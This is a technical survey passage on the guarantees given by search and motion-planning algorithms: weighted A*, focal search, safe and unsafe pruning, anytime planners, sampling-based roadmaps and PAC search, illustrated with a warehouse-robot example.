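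The plans were much better than the guarantee required. Even with w = 10, average costs never exceeded 2.3 times the optimum. *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A∗'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (Holte, Majadas and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern on 568 planning competition problems, using weights from 1.2 to 16 and six heuristics. With five of the heuristics, the median plan was optimal at every weight, and three quarters of the plans cost less than 1.15 times the optimum. With the sixth, the median rose to 1.1 times the optimum at a weight of 16. These problems were relatively easy, though, because Holte and colleagues started with 842 problems whose optimal costs were known and kept only those that every combination of weight and heuristic solved within 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. The results are weak evidence of how far from optimal the plans would be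 on harder problems.

### Focal search

In weighted A*, the same heuristic guides the search and supports the guarantee. Focal search, which Judea Pearl and Jin Kim published in 1982, uses a separate function for each. It calculates f = g + h with an admissible heuristic and tracks f_min, the lowest f on the frontier. A second function, the guide, chooses among the frontier states whose f is at most w·f_min. The guide can be any function, including a neural network or one that wildly overestimates.

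Suppose w = 1.2 and the guide ranks places with fewer other robots first, which favours the side corridor. After the search processes the dock, the side corridor has an f of 9 and the main aisle has an f of 10. The limit is 1.2 × 9 = 10.8, so both are eligible, and the search processes the side corridor first. The frontier then contains the main aisle at 10 and the packing station at 12. f_min is now 10, which raises the limit to 12, so the search can accept R2. With w = 1.1, the limit would be 11, and the search would have to process the main aisle, where it would find R1.

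The search returns only eligible goals, so the returned goal's cost C satisfies C ≤ w·f_min. At that point the frontier still holds a state on a cheapest plan with an exact g, and the heuristic in f is admissible, so f_min ≤ C*, the cost of that plan. Therefore C ≤ w·C*. The proof doesn't depend on the guide, so the bound holds even if a bad guide slows the search.

A common cause of slow searches is that f_min barely rises. The guide keeps choosing states other than the one with the lowest f, so the limit doesn't change and good states just above it remain ineligible. *Accelerating Focal Search in Multi-Agent Path Finding with Tighter Lower Bounds* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for teams of robots, such as those in automated warehouses. An existing planner, ECBS, plans each robot's path by focal search, using the number of collisions as the guide, and adds constraints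 when paths collide. The paper's version, DECBS, first runs A* to find the exact cost of the robot's cheapest path under the current constraints, then searches with w times that cost as the limit.

In one example, f_min is 10 and w is 1.1, so the limit is 11 and excludes a good path that costs 12. If A* finds that the cheapest path costs 11, the limit becomes 12.1 and the search can take the good path immediately. Across 270,000 test cases on six maps, the second search usually saved more time than it took. When robots were moderately or densely packed, DECBS was 23.5% faster on average than ECBS with the same bound.

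*Probabilistic Focal Search* (Vu, Le and colleagues, 2026) instead presents PFS, an algorithm that follows the guide with probability p at each step and otherwise takes the state with the lowest f. Taking the lowest-f state tends to raise f_min. Both choices are always eligible, so the proof for focal search still applies and the bound holds on every run, whatever the value of p. The next table gives results for p = 0.7, combined over seven values of w from 1.05 to 2. The travelling salesperson problem (TSP) asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Unsolved runs count as 300 seconds, the time limit.

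| Benchmark | Solved by focal search | Solved by PFS | Mean time, focal search | Mean time, PFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-puzzle | 44.3% | 83.6% | 169 s | 51 s |
| TSP, 40 cities | 78.6% | 99.4% | 83 s | 4 s |
| TSP, 50 cities | 58.3% | 96.4% | 135 s | 15 s |
| Pancake sorting | 70.2% | 72.0% | 90 s | 85 s |

PFS helped little in pancake sorting because the cost limit rarely held back the search. In one instance with w = 1.25, f_min stayed at 98, so plans costing up to 122.5 were eligible from the start. Both algorithms found a plan costing 117, but PFS took 30 more steps. The random steps also slowed PFS when w was large. At w = 2, both algorithms solved all the 50-city problems, but PFS took almost twice as long.

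### When the cheapest plan is outside the search

All these bounds are relative to the plans that the search can generate. Let C* be the lowest cost in the full solution space and C' the lowest cost in the searched space. Removing plans cannot lower the true remaining cost from a state, so an admissible heuristic is still admissible in the searched space. The proofs then hold with C' in place of C*, and the planner returns a plan that costs at most w·C'. The ratio of that plan's cost to C* is therefore at most w × (C'/C*), where C'/C* is the *omission factor*.

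Suppose a pruning rule drops the drive from the dock to the main aisle. This removes R1, which takes 10 minutes, from the searched space, and the fastest remaining route is R2, which takes 12 minutes. With w = 1.2, the guarantee covers any plan of up to 1.2 × 12 = 14.4 minutes, which is 1.44 times the true optimum. R3, which takes 14 minutes, would also satisfy the guarantee if it were on the action list.

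When the planner runs, w is known but the omission factor is not. The planner would run the same way if the missing route took 2 minutes, but the omission factor would then be 6 and the plan could take 7.2 times as long as the optimal one. If pruning removes every plan, the planner returns none, and w provides no guarantee.

Many robots plan on a grid, although they can move in any direction on a real floor. In *Path-length analysis for grid-based path planning*, Bailey, Nash and colleagues (2021) proved how much longer the shortest grid path can be than the shortest real path. On a square grid with moves in four directions, the worst ratio is √2, or about 1.41. A destination 10 metres east and 10 metres north is 20 metres away along the grid but 14.1 metres away in a straight line. With eight directions, the worst ratio is about 1.08. These figures hold for any arrangement of blocked squares.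 A planner with w = 1.2 on an eight-direction grid therefore returns a path at most 1.2 × 1.08, or about 1.30, times as long as the shortest real one.

The result assumes that the robot is a point and that obstacles fill whole squares. The proof doesn't cover shortcuts through squares that the grid marks as blocked but a robot could squeeze through. Bailey and colleagues could calculate the factor because the omitted paths have a simple geometry. No comparable factor is available for an arbitrary list of missing actions.

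### Pruning rules that keep a cheapest plan

Some pruning rules have an omission factor of exactly 1. Under the usual definition, given in *Some Orders Are Important* (2024), a rule for discarding actions is *safe* if, from every state, the cheapest plan costs the same with the rule as without it. "Safe" refers only to cost, so such a rule may discard many plans, including some with a lower collision risk, as long as one of the cheapest remains.

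Partial-order reduction, which skips redundant orderings of actions, can be safe in this sense. If ten robots each have to make one independent move, they can pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished moves. With a fixed order there are only 11. A common version works with *strong stubborn sets*. In each state, the planner builds a set of actions that meets three conditions:

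- The set contains at least one action from every plan that starts in this state.
- For each action in the set that can't take place yet, it also contains a group of actions of which at least one must come first.
- For each action in the set that can take place now, it also contains every action that interferes with it, meaning that one prevents the other or that their order changes the result.

The planner then tries only the applicable actions in the set. For the ten robots, the first robot's move is enough, because every plan includes it and nothing interferes with it. In *About Partial Order Reduction in Planning and Computer Aided Verification*, Wehrle and Helmert (2012) state that whenever this method prunes an optimal plan, it keeps another ordering of the same actions.

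*Symmetry elimination* treats states as equivalent if they differ only by swapping identical objects, such as two identical vans in each other's positions. The search keeps one state from each group of equivalent states. Wehrle, Helmert and colleagues proved in *Integrating Partial Order Reduction and Symmetry Elimination for Cost-Optimal Classical Planning* that a planner can combine this with strong stubborn sets and still find an optimal plan. On 1,396 competition tasks, plain A* solved 762, A* with stubborn sets alone solved 805, A* with symmetry elimination alone solved 828, and A* with both solved 859.

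The proof that a planner can discard duplicate actions requires a symmetry that leaves the current state unchanged. Two vans may be interchangeable in the task as a whole, but if van A is next to the parcel and van B is across town, swapping them changes the state. Discarding van A's actions as duplicates could then discard the optimal plan.

*Dominance pruning* compares states that aren't equivalent. In *Simulation-Based Admissible Dominance Pruning*, Torralba and Hoffmann discard a state if the search has already reached another state at the same or lower cost, and the remaining cost from that other state is also no higher. In a delivery task, having a parcel on the truck is at least as good as having it at any location other than its destination, all else being equal. The planner can therefore ignore states in which the truck has dropped the parcel anywhere else. If some actions have zero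 cost, two states might each be the next step in the other's cheapest plan. To avoid discarding both, Torralba and Hoffmann also require that, if the remaining costs are equal, the state they keep needs no more zero-cost actions than the one they discard.

A planner that discards paths by comparing them needs a sound comparison to keep its bound on cost. *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (Tang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) offers two kinds of dominance check for robots that move among moving obstacles. The exact check discards a path only if an earlier path covers all the positions and times it could reach, and the planner keeps its bound when it uses this check. The approximate checks are faster but don't have this guarantee.

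Published proofs of safe pruning have sometimes been wrong. Wehrle and Helmert found an error in a method called expansion core, using a task with two actions. As an illustration, suppose a warehouse robot has to collect a parcel and switch off the lights. Collecting the parcel requires power, and the light switch also cuts the power, so the robot must collect the parcel first. The method selected actions for the goal of having the lights off without accounting for the switch's effect on the power. It therefore allowed only switching off the lights at the start, which led to a dead end. Wehrle and Helmert corrected the method and proved that the corrected version is a special case of strong stubborn sets.

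### Pruning rules that may lose it

Beam search discards states that rank below others, without proving that they can't lead to a better plan. The narrow beam in the warehouse lost R1 this way. A fixed-width beam therefore has no bound on its omission factor. *Rectangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that repeatedly returns to explore alternatives at every depth, so that it finds an optimal plan if it has enough time.

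Learned filters have the same weakness. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Long-Horizon Task Planning Under Complex Logical Constraints* (2026) reviews systems that predict which objects matter for a task and remove the others before planning. One of them, PLOI, can cut planning time substantially, and a successor, Flax, adds a step that restores essential objects the filter removed. This helps the planner find a plan but doesn't guarantee that the plan is close to optimal, because the filter may also have removed an object that is unnecessary but useful, such as a shorter corridor.

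*Revisiting Landmarks* (2025) uses earlier plans to learn *landmarks*, things that every plan for a task should have to achieve, and prunes the search with them. In most of its tests, the planner explored fewer states with pruning on and solved no fewer tasks. With one set of landmarks, however, it failed on three tasks with pruning on. Pruning can remove the only plan if the learned landmarks are incomplete and contain a loop with a wrong action.

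A learned score can guide focal search instead of pruning states. This would preserve the suboptimality bound, but the search would have to keep the low-ranked states in memory.

### Calculating the ratio after the search

If a separate computation gives a lower bound L on the cost of every plan, then a plan of cost U costs at most U/L times the optimum, even if the planner used a beam or a learned filter. L has to be computed from the full model, including any actions the planner pruned.

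In the warehouse, one step of A* on the full graph gives a useful L. After A* processes the dock, its frontier contains the side corridor at f = 9 and the main aisle at f = 10. Every route passes through one of them, so no route takes less than 9 minutes. If a pruned search has returned R2, then U = 12, L = 9 and the plan takes at most 12/9, or about 1.33, times as long as the optimum. This bound is better than the 1.44 that the omission allowed, and it doesn't require knowing the omission factor. An independent program can check such an L using Dold and colleagues' certificates.

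A bounded-suboptimal search that doesn't lose cheapest plans produces a lower bound L as it runs, because its f_min never exceeds the optimal cost C*. *Anytime Heuristic Search* notes, in its account of weighted A*, that the ratio of the plan's cost to L gives a tighter bound than w, and that this bound improves as the search continues, even if w stays the same.

*Anytime Heuristic Search* (2011) uses U for the cost of the incumbent, the best plan so far, and L for the least f of any state still on the frontier. When weighted A* returned R2 with w = 1.5, U was 12 and L was 10, the ordinary f of the main aisle. R2 therefore cost at most 12/10 = 1.2 times the optimum, which is a tighter bound than the factor of 1.5 that weighted A* guarantees with this w.

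Holte and colleagues derive another ratio from F, the largest weighted f that the search took from its frontier. In one of their examples, w is 10, the cheapest plan costs 20 and weighted A* returns one that costs 22. F is 182, which gives a bound of about 1.2, while the true ratio is 1.1. They prove that if the heuristic is consistent, U/f_min is at least as tight. With other admissible heuristics, a planner can calculate both and report the smaller.

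A pruned search can't use its own frontier in this way. If pruning has dropped the drive to the main aisle, the frontier after expanding the side corridor contains only the packing station, at 12. Dividing 12 by 12 gives a ratio of 1, so the planner would wrongly certify R2 as optimal. To avoid this, the planner can record the lowest f among the states it discards and use it as L if it is lower than f_min. The narrow beam discarded the main aisle at f = 10, which would give the correct ratio of 1.2. If a rule skips an action without generating the next state, the planner can record the f of the current state instead. For the dock this is 8, which gives a valid but weaker ratio of 1.5.

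A high ratio can mean that the plan is poor or that L is too low. More search on the full model can raise L, and in the warehouse a second step of A* raises it from 9 to 10. If all costs are multiples of some unit, Shperberg and colleagues also round L up to the next multiple, which takes little computation. For example, if every action takes a whole number of minutes, an L of 9.2 becomes 10.

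## What is guaranteed when planning is stopped early?

A robot often has to move before its planner has finished. An *anytime planner* returns its best plan so far when interrupted, and improves that plan if it has more time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term "anytime algorithm" in 1988. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein distinguished *interruptible* algorithms, which can stop at any moment, from *contract* algorithms, which need to know their time limit in advance. For example, a beam search with a ten-second contract could use the widest beam it can process in ten seconds, but if interrupted after nine, it may have no plan.

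Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, makes it interruptible. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run ends. For example, after almost 15 seconds, the 8-second run is still incomplete, so the best available plan comes from the 4-second run. Even in this worst case, the repeated runs take less than four times as long as the single run that produced the plan.

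### ARA* on the warehouse graph

*ARA* (Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun) presents Anytime Repairing A*, or ARA*, an interruptible planner that runs weighted A* in rounds and lowers the weight w each time. The first round uses a large w to find a plan quickly. Each later round continues from the previous frontier instead of starting again at the initial state. ARA* requires a consistent heuristic, which the warehouse graph has.

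| Round | w | States processed | Plan | Reported bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Dock, side corridor | R2, 12 minutes | 12/10 = 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | None | R2, 12 minutes | 12/10 = 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | Main aisle | R1, 10 minutes | 10/10 = 1 |

In round 1, the side corridor has a weighted f of 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 and the main aisle has 4 + 2 × 6 = 16. ARA* processes the side corridor and reaches the packing station at 12, which is below 16, so the round ends. The weight alone guarantees a factor of 2, but ARA* also calculates the ratio U/L and reports the smaller number. In round 2, the main aisle's weighted f falls to 13, which is still above 12, so ARA* processes no states. In round 3 it falls to 10, and ARA* processes the main aisle and finds R1. ARA* processed three states in all, while three separate weighted A* searches would have processed seven.

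Sometimes a round finds a faster way to a state it has already processed. ARA* records the new time but puts the state on a waiting list until the next round. Each round therefore processes a state at most once, and Likhachev and colleagues prove that the plan still takes at most w times as long as the fastest plan. ARA* includes the states on the waiting list when it calculates L.

Reusing work can save a lot of time. In one test on a simulated robot arm with six joints, ARA* reached a bound of 4.5 in 11.7 seconds, while separate searches took 27.4 minutes. But an early bound can be very loose. For an arm with 20 joints, ARA* could guarantee only that the cost of its plan after 90 seconds was at most 14.9 times the optimum.

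### Continuing or restarting

*Anytime Heuristic Search* presents anytime weighted A*, which keeps the weight w fixed and continues searching after it finds the first plan. The algorithm discards every state whose unweighted f is at least the cost of the best plan found so far, because such a state can't lead to a lower-cost plan. When no states remain to be processed, the best plan found is optimal. If the search finds a lower-cost path to a state it has already processed, it processes that state again without waiting for a new round.

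This repeats some work, but postponing the work can be worse, because every path through a state on the waiting list stays longer than necessary. On the 8-puzzle, a smaller version of the 15-puzzle, ARA* expanded more than four times as many states as anytime weighted A* when both started with a weight of 3. The two performed about equally well on five of eight planning problems, and ARA* did worse on the other three. *Anytime Heuristic Search* suggests that ARA* does well in robot path planning because many paths have almost the same cost.

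Both methods keep the frontier after finding a plan. *The Joy of Forgetting* (Richter, Thayer and Ruml, 2010) shows that this can keep the search adjusting the last few steps of the plan, because many frontier states are close to the goal and have low heuristic values. The paper's restarting weighted A* empties the frontier, lowers w and begins again from the initial state, but keeps the heuristic values and the best paths found so far. In the paper's planning experiments, calculating the heuristic took 80% of the time, so keeping the values avoided repeating the slowest part of the work.

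In one task, a robot with two arms had to carry 42 balls to another room. Every version of weighted A* first found a plan of 165 steps that moved one ball at a time. The version that restarted the search found the optimal plan of 125 steps in less than a second. The versions that continued the old search never changed anything before step 145. They shortened the plan to 161 steps and found no improvement in the remaining 29 minutes.

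In 65% of 1,096 competition tasks, restarting weighted A* matched the best plan found by any tested algorithm, and no other algorithm did so in more than 51%. These experiments used FF's heuristic, which can overestimate, so the weights gave no bound on the cost of the plans.

### What an anytime planner promises

Anytime planners are useful because they can guarantee that a plan is available on interruption, that plans don't get worse as the search continues, and that the search converges to an optimal plan. Each guarantee requires different conditions, and none is of any use to the user until the planner has found its first plan.

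A planner can guarantee a plan when it is interrupted only if there is a limit on how long it takes to find the first one. ARA* has such a limit in principle, because its first round processes each state at most once, but the limit can be very high, since the arm with six joints has over 3 billion states. In the experiments by Richter and colleagues, the weighted A* methods still had no plan for 16% of the tasks after 30 minutes. A system that must have an action ready by a deadline therefore needs a fallback checked in advance.

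A planner's result never gets worse with more time if the planner stores the best plan found so far and replaces it only when it finds a better one. This holds for any heuristic and any pruning rule. A planner that returns only its latest result lacks this guarantee, since widening the beam sometimes leads to a worse plan. The guarantee assumes that the task doesn't change during planning. If a door closes, for example, the stored plan may no longer work.

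Convergence to an optimal plan requires the most assumptions. *Anytime Heuristic Search* proves that anytime weighted A* ends with an optimal plan if the heuristic is admissible and the task meets the conditions that A* needs on infinite graphs. As in the proof for A*, until the search finds an optimal plan, the frontier contains a state on a cheapest path whose f is at most the optimal cost, C*. The search can't discard this state, because its f is below the incumbent's cost. It also can't postpone the state forever, because the state's weighted f is at most w·C* and only finitely many states have an f that low. Unsafe pruning breaks this proof, as it does the one for weighted A*. Even when the proof applies, the user can't tell from it how long convergence will take.

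### Widening a restricted search

A beam search can become complete by relaxing its pruning in stages. Zhang (1998), in *Complete Anytime Beam Search*, repeats the search with a weaker pruning rule each time, until the last round has no unsafe pruning. Zhou and Hansen (2005), in *Beam-Stack Search*, point out that only this last round guarantees completeness, and that it needs as much memory as an unrestricted search. For a breadth-first search, memory use typically grows exponentially with depth.

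Zhou and Hansen's planner keeps the beam narrow and goes back for the states it discarded. At each depth, it records the range of f-values it has admitted. In the warehouse, a beam of one state first admits the side corridor at f = 9, discards the main aisle at f = 10 and finds R2, which takes 12 minutes. The planner then returns to the dock and admits only states with an f of at least 10 and below 12, so it takes the main aisle and finds R1. Memory use is proportional to the beam width times the depth, but the number of returns can grow exponentially with depth.

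Limited discrepancy search concentrates on the heuristic's early mistakes. Ordinary backtracking revises the latest decision first, so after a wrong choice near the start it can spend all its time in a branch with no solution. In *Limited Discrepancy Search*, Harvey and Ginsberg (1995) count each departure from the heuristic's first choice as a discrepancy. The first round allows no discrepancies, and each later round allows one more. Of the more than a billion paths through 30 yes-or-no decisions, one has no discrepancies, 30 have one and 435 have two. When the limit reaches 30, the search covers every path, so it is complete.

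Harvey and Ginsberg calculated the chances of success for a tree of this depth in which about one path in 1,000 led to a solution. When only one of two branches contained a solution, their heuristic chose it seven times out of eight. Trying 11 paths then gave an 80% chance of success, whereas random sampling needed 1,300. The calculation assumes that the heuristic is equally reliable at every depth, although they found that heuristics tend to be worse near the start. They also argue that the later rounds don't matter in practice, because trying a different heuristic is a better use of the time. Few users would reach the last round, which is needed for completeness.

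Several variants make the method more efficient. *Improved Limited Discrepancy Search* generates each full-length path only once, instead of repeating the paths from earlier rounds. *Limited Discrepancy Beam Search* (Furcy and Koenig, 2005) combines discrepancies with a beam to get a complete search that uses limited memory.

A planner can also switch to an unrestricted search when the restricted one fails, as FF does. Thomas, Wissow and colleagues, in *Bounded-Suboptimal Beam Search*, build the switch into a single search. Their beam admits only states whose f is at most w·f_min, and a second list keeps every state the beam leaves out. When the beam runs out of candidates, the search starts a new beam from the state with the lowest f on the list. They prove that the method is complete and bounded-suboptimal if the state space is finite, costs are positive and the heuristic is admissible.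 However, the list uses up the memory that a beam normally saves. They tested the method only on the 15-puzzle, which has no dead ends, and dead ends are a known difficulty for beam searches.

Some actions have infinitely many versions, such as "drive forward x metres" for any x between 0 and 10. No beam is wide enough to hold all the resulting states. In *Handling Infinite Domain Parameters in Planning Through Best-First Search*, Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues (2025) let the planner return to the same state repeatedly. Each time, it draws one value of x at random, adds the resulting state to the frontier and puts the original state back with a worse score, so that the planner also explores other states. They argue that the probability of finding a plan, if one exists, approaches 1 as the search continues if the planner can draw any value and the scores of returned states keep getting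 worse.

The proof assumes that each value has a positive chance of being drawn, which isn't true for a continuous range. If the robot can reach a gap by driving between 4.9 and 5.1 metres, each uniform draw from a 10-metre range has a 2% chance of working, and enough draws will almost certainly succeed. If only exactly 5 metres works, the chance is zero however long the search runs.

Widening can restore an action that is on the planner's list but was skipped by a pruning rule. Widening can't add actions to the list, so even an unlimited beam misses R3 in the warehouse example. Allowing more discrepancies doesn't help either, because every branch of the search tree is a listed action.

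### When to stop

A planner can stop at a deadline, when U/L reaches a target, or when it has proved that no remaining state can lead to a cheaper plan. The ratio and the proof are valid only if the planner accounts for every state it discarded without proof. Thomas and colleagues use the ratio in a second algorithm, based on rectangle search. If this algorithm finds a plan before it can bound the plan's quality, it keeps searching until the plan's cost is at most w·f_min.

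A lack of progress is weak evidence that the plan is good. ARA* returned R2 in its first two rounds, so a rule that stops when two rounds return the same result would have missed R1. In the task with 42 balls, the planners that continued their old search spent 29 minutes without improving a plan that was 36 steps longer than the optimum. But anytime weighted A* usually finds an optimal plan before it can prove it optimal, so waiting for a ratio of 1 can take a long time without changing the plan.

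### Lower cost, higher risk

The guarantee that plans don't get worse applies only to the quantity the planner minimises, which here is travel time. When ARA* replaces R2 with R1, the travel time falls from 12 minutes to 10, but the collision risk rises from 1% to 4%, so interrupting the planner earlier would have produced the safer route.

Adding risk to the cost helps, but the guarantee still bounds only the total cost. On an outdoor robot, Likhachev and colleagues gave a high cost to the area around each obstacle, which makes paths through that area less likely but doesn't forbid them. In the warehouse, suppose each percentage point of collision risk counts as one extra minute. R1 then costs 14 and R2 costs 13, so R2 is better. With w = 1.2, however, the planner may return any plan that costs up to 15.6, including R1.

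With a fixed limit on risk, such as 2%, the planner accepts only plans that meet it, so any faster plan it finds later also meets the limit. The first acceptable plan may take longer to find, and the actual risk may exceed the limit if the model's risk figures are too low. The planner must also keep a slow, low-risk path to a state alongside a fast, high-risk one. A* normally keeps only the faster path, which may exceed the limit by the time it reaches the goal.

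If a search measures safety directly, the effect of stopping it early depends on what it leaves out. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) rates the safety of a robot's state by searching for the control sequence with the largest safety margin at its most dangerous moment. A narrow beam examines fewer sequences, so it can only make the rating too low compared with a full search over the same number of steps. Searching too few steps ahead can make the rating too high. For example, a robot on rails that needs 4 metres to stop and is 3 metres from a barrier appears safe if the search covers only the next 2 metres.

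## Can the chance of a missed solution be bounded?

When a planner can't rule out missing a plan, it may be possible to bound the probability that it does. The meaning of this probability depends on what varies at random. In sampling-based motion planning, the task is fixed and the planner's random choices vary. In probably approximately correct (PAC) search, the tasks vary, and the planner may make no random choices. Conservative action models, which a program learns from records of past plans, involve one probability over the records and another over future tasks.

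### Planning with random samples

A robot arm with six joints has a six-dimensional *configuration space*, in which each point is one combination of joint angles. The *free space* is the part where the arm touches no obstacle. Finding a path through free space is PSPACE-hard even in a basic version of the problem, and the complete algorithms for it are too slow in practice, so many planners use random samples instead.

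A *probabilistic roadmap* (PRM) planner draws n random points in free space, links nearby points if the straight line between them is free, and searches the resulting graph for a path. A *rapidly-exploring random tree* (RRT) planner grows a tree from the starting point by repeatedly drawing a random point, finding the nearest point in the tree, and extending a branch from there towards the new point if no obstacle is in the way.

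A path has clearance c if every point on it is at least a distance c from every obstacle. Karaman and Frazzoli (2011), in *Sampling-based Algorithms for Optimal Motion Planning*, call a planner *probabilistically complete* if, for every task that has a path with positive clearance, the probability of finding a path tends to 1 as the number of samples grows. If the only path leads through a gap exactly as wide as the robot, the probability tends to 0 unless the sampling is tailored to that gap.

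RRT and the simplest form of PRM are probabilistically complete, but small changes to a planner can remove this property. Karaman and Frazzoli prove that if a PRM planner links each point only to its nearest neighbour, the probability of failure tends to 1.

A planner is *asymptotically optimal* if, with probability 1, the cost of its best path converges to the lowest possible cost as the number of samples grows. RRT isn't, because it never revises a connection. Karaman and Frazzoli's variant RRT* achieves this property by connecting each new point to the nearby point that gives the lowest-cost path from the start, then rerouting neighbours through the new point wherever that lowers the cost of reaching them. Their PRM* achieves it by shrinking the distance over which it links points as the number of samples grows.

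### A narrow passage

Both properties describe what happens in the limit. Suppose that a robot can reach its goal only through a gap between two shelves, and that the planner needs at least one sample in the gap. If the gap takes up a share p of the free space, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This tends to 0 for any positive p, but the number of samples needed varies enormously:

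| Share of free space in the gap | Chance that 300 samples all miss it | Samples needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 3 million |

The last row is plausible, because a gap that spans a tenth of the range of each of six joints takes up a millionth of the configuration space.

The same arithmetic limits asymptotic optimality. If there is also a longer route that avoids the gap, RRT* may find it quickly and then keep returning it for millions of samples, until one lands in the gap. During that time, the planner's output looks the same as if the gap didn't exist.

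For PRM and RRT, the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of samples n, staying below e^(−an) once n exceeds some n₀. But a and n₀ depend on the shape of the free space and on the goal, so a user can't calculate them without knowing how narrow the passages are.

### A bound for finitely many samples

A finite bound becomes possible if the user specifies how wide a passage the planner has to find. Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, prove one for a PRM planner that links points up to a distance of 4r apart. Let d be the number of dimensions, p the share of free space that a ball of radius r takes up, and γ the acceptable probability of failure. The planner needs

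n ≥ max{ (4/p) · log₂(2/γ), (8d/p) · log₂(13/p) }

samples. With probability at least 1 − γ, it then finds a path between any start and goal that some path with clearance 2r connects.

The proof starts from an older result in learning theory, which shows that, with probability at least 1 − γ, this many random samples cover the free space, so that every point in it has a sample within distance r. The rest of the proof concerns a path with clearance 2r, marked at points no more than 2r apart. Each mark has a sample within r, so the samples for two neighbouring marks are at most r + 2r + r = 4r apart, and the planner tries to link them. Every point on the line between these samples is within 2r of one of the two marks, so the line is free. The links therefore form a chain from the start to the goal.

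Shaw and colleagues tested how tight the bound is, using a problem with two square rooms, each 1 unit wide, joined by a hallway 1 unit long. In two dimensions, with a hallway 0.25 wide, the middle of the hallway has a clearance of 0.125, so r is 0.0625 and p is about 0.0055. For γ = 0.01, the formula gives about 33,000 samples. A numerical method that skips one of the looser steps in the proof reduces this to 18,600. In the experiment, 1,000 samples were enough in all 100 runs. The table compares the numerical bound with the measured success rates, including those for versions with more dimensions.

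| Hallway width | Dimensions | Runs that found a path, 100 samples | Runs that found a path, 1,000 samples | Samples the bound requires for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 93% | 100% | 37,300 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 19% | 100% | 18,600 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0% | 95% | 324,000 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 6.4 million |
| 0.125 | 2 | 0% | 95% | 78,800 |
| 0.125 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 2.9 million |

The bound is loose mainly because it requires samples to cover the whole space densely, including the corners of the rooms, which the path never visits. Shaw and colleagues conclude that it is still too loose to be a practical guarantee. They also tried to extend it to the more commonly used planners that link each point to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, but the conditions of the resulting theorem can't all hold at once.

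If a path with clearance 2r exists, the planner has at most a 1% chance of finding nothing after drawing the required number of samples. A failed search doesn't make it 99% certain that no such path exists, because that probability also depends on how likely such a path was before the search. The planner may also have missed a narrower path, but a user can make narrower paths irrelevant by setting 2r to the smallest clearance at which the robot can reliably follow a path.

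Similar bounds exist for path length. *Sampling-based Roadmap Planners are Probably Near-Optimal after Finite Computation* (Dobson, Moustakides and Bekris, 2014) bounds the probability that a PRM* path is close in length to the shortest path with a given clearance. The comparison excludes paths through tighter gaps, even if they are much shorter.

### Proving that no path exists

No number of failed samples proves that a path doesn't exist. A proof needs a barrier, which *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs* (2024) describes as the set of configurations where a continuous function M equals zero. The proof must show that M has opposite signs at the start and the goal, and that every configuration where M is zero is inside an obstacle. Because M is continuous, any path from start to goal must pass through a configuration where M is zero, and there the robot hits an obstacle. For a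 small robot on a flat floor, the barrier could be an unbroken ring of walls around the goal. The barrier serves the same purpose as the closed set of states in an unsolvability certificate.

The barrier doesn't have to describe every obstacle. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (2025) divides the configuration space into cells and maps only enough of the obstacle region to put the start and goal in separate free regions. According to Shaw and colleagues, proofs based on such approximations hold only up to the approximation's accuracy. *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (2026) also looks for the obstacles that separate the start from the goal, so an operator would know what to move.

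All these results hold only for the space as the map shows it. If the map shows the door at the start of R3 as a solid wall, no sample falls in the doorway, and a barrier can run through it.

### PAC search

Bounded-suboptimal planners guarantee a cost ratio for every task. Stern, Felner and Holte (2011), in *Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search*, require the ratio only for most tasks. A PAC search algorithm takes two numbers, ε and δ. If S is a start state drawn at random from some distribution, the algorithm must satisfy

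Pr( cost of the returned plan ≤ (1 + ε) · h*(S) ) > 1 − δ

where h*(S) is the lowest possible cost from S. Weighted A* with w = 1 + ε is the special case in which δ is 0.

Their method runs an anytime planner and checks, whenever it finds a better plan, whether the plan is probably good enough. A plan of cost U is good enough if U ≤ (1 + ε) · h*(s), but h*(s) is unknown. The planner does have the estimate h(s), and it can use past experience of how far the heuristic underestimates. Before the planner goes into use, its developers solve a large random sample of tasks optimally and record the ratio h*/h for each one. The search stops when

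Pr( h*/h ≥ U / (h(s) · (1 + ε)) ) > 1 − δ

in this sample. For example, let h(s) be 50 and both ε and δ be 0.1. If the planner has found a plan of cost 60, the threshold is 60/55, or about 1.09. In the sample of 15-puzzle tasks that Stern and colleagues collected, more than 90% had a ratio of at least 1.09, so the search stops. If the plan costs 70, the threshold is 1.27. Most tasks had a lower ratio than that, so the search continues.

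The rule is sound if the sample is representative. The search stops only when the threshold is so low that less than a fraction δ of all tasks have a ratio below it. The search can stop with a bad plan only on one of these tasks, and the probability of drawing one is less than δ.

### Results on the 15-puzzle

Stern and colleagues took the ratios from 1,000 random instances and tested the rule on 100 others, using anytime weighted A*. The table shows the average number of states expanded. In the last two columns, the search used a weight larger than the allowed cost ratio, so its first plan wasn't guaranteed to be within that ratio.

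| Allowed cost ratio | Weight equal to the ratio, guaranteed | Larger weight, 100% confidence | Larger weight, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9,369 | 23,165 (w = 1.25) | 20,619 |
| 1.25 | 1,865 | 7,079 (w = 1.5) | 1,786 |
| 1.5 | 993 | 782 (w = 2) | 603 |

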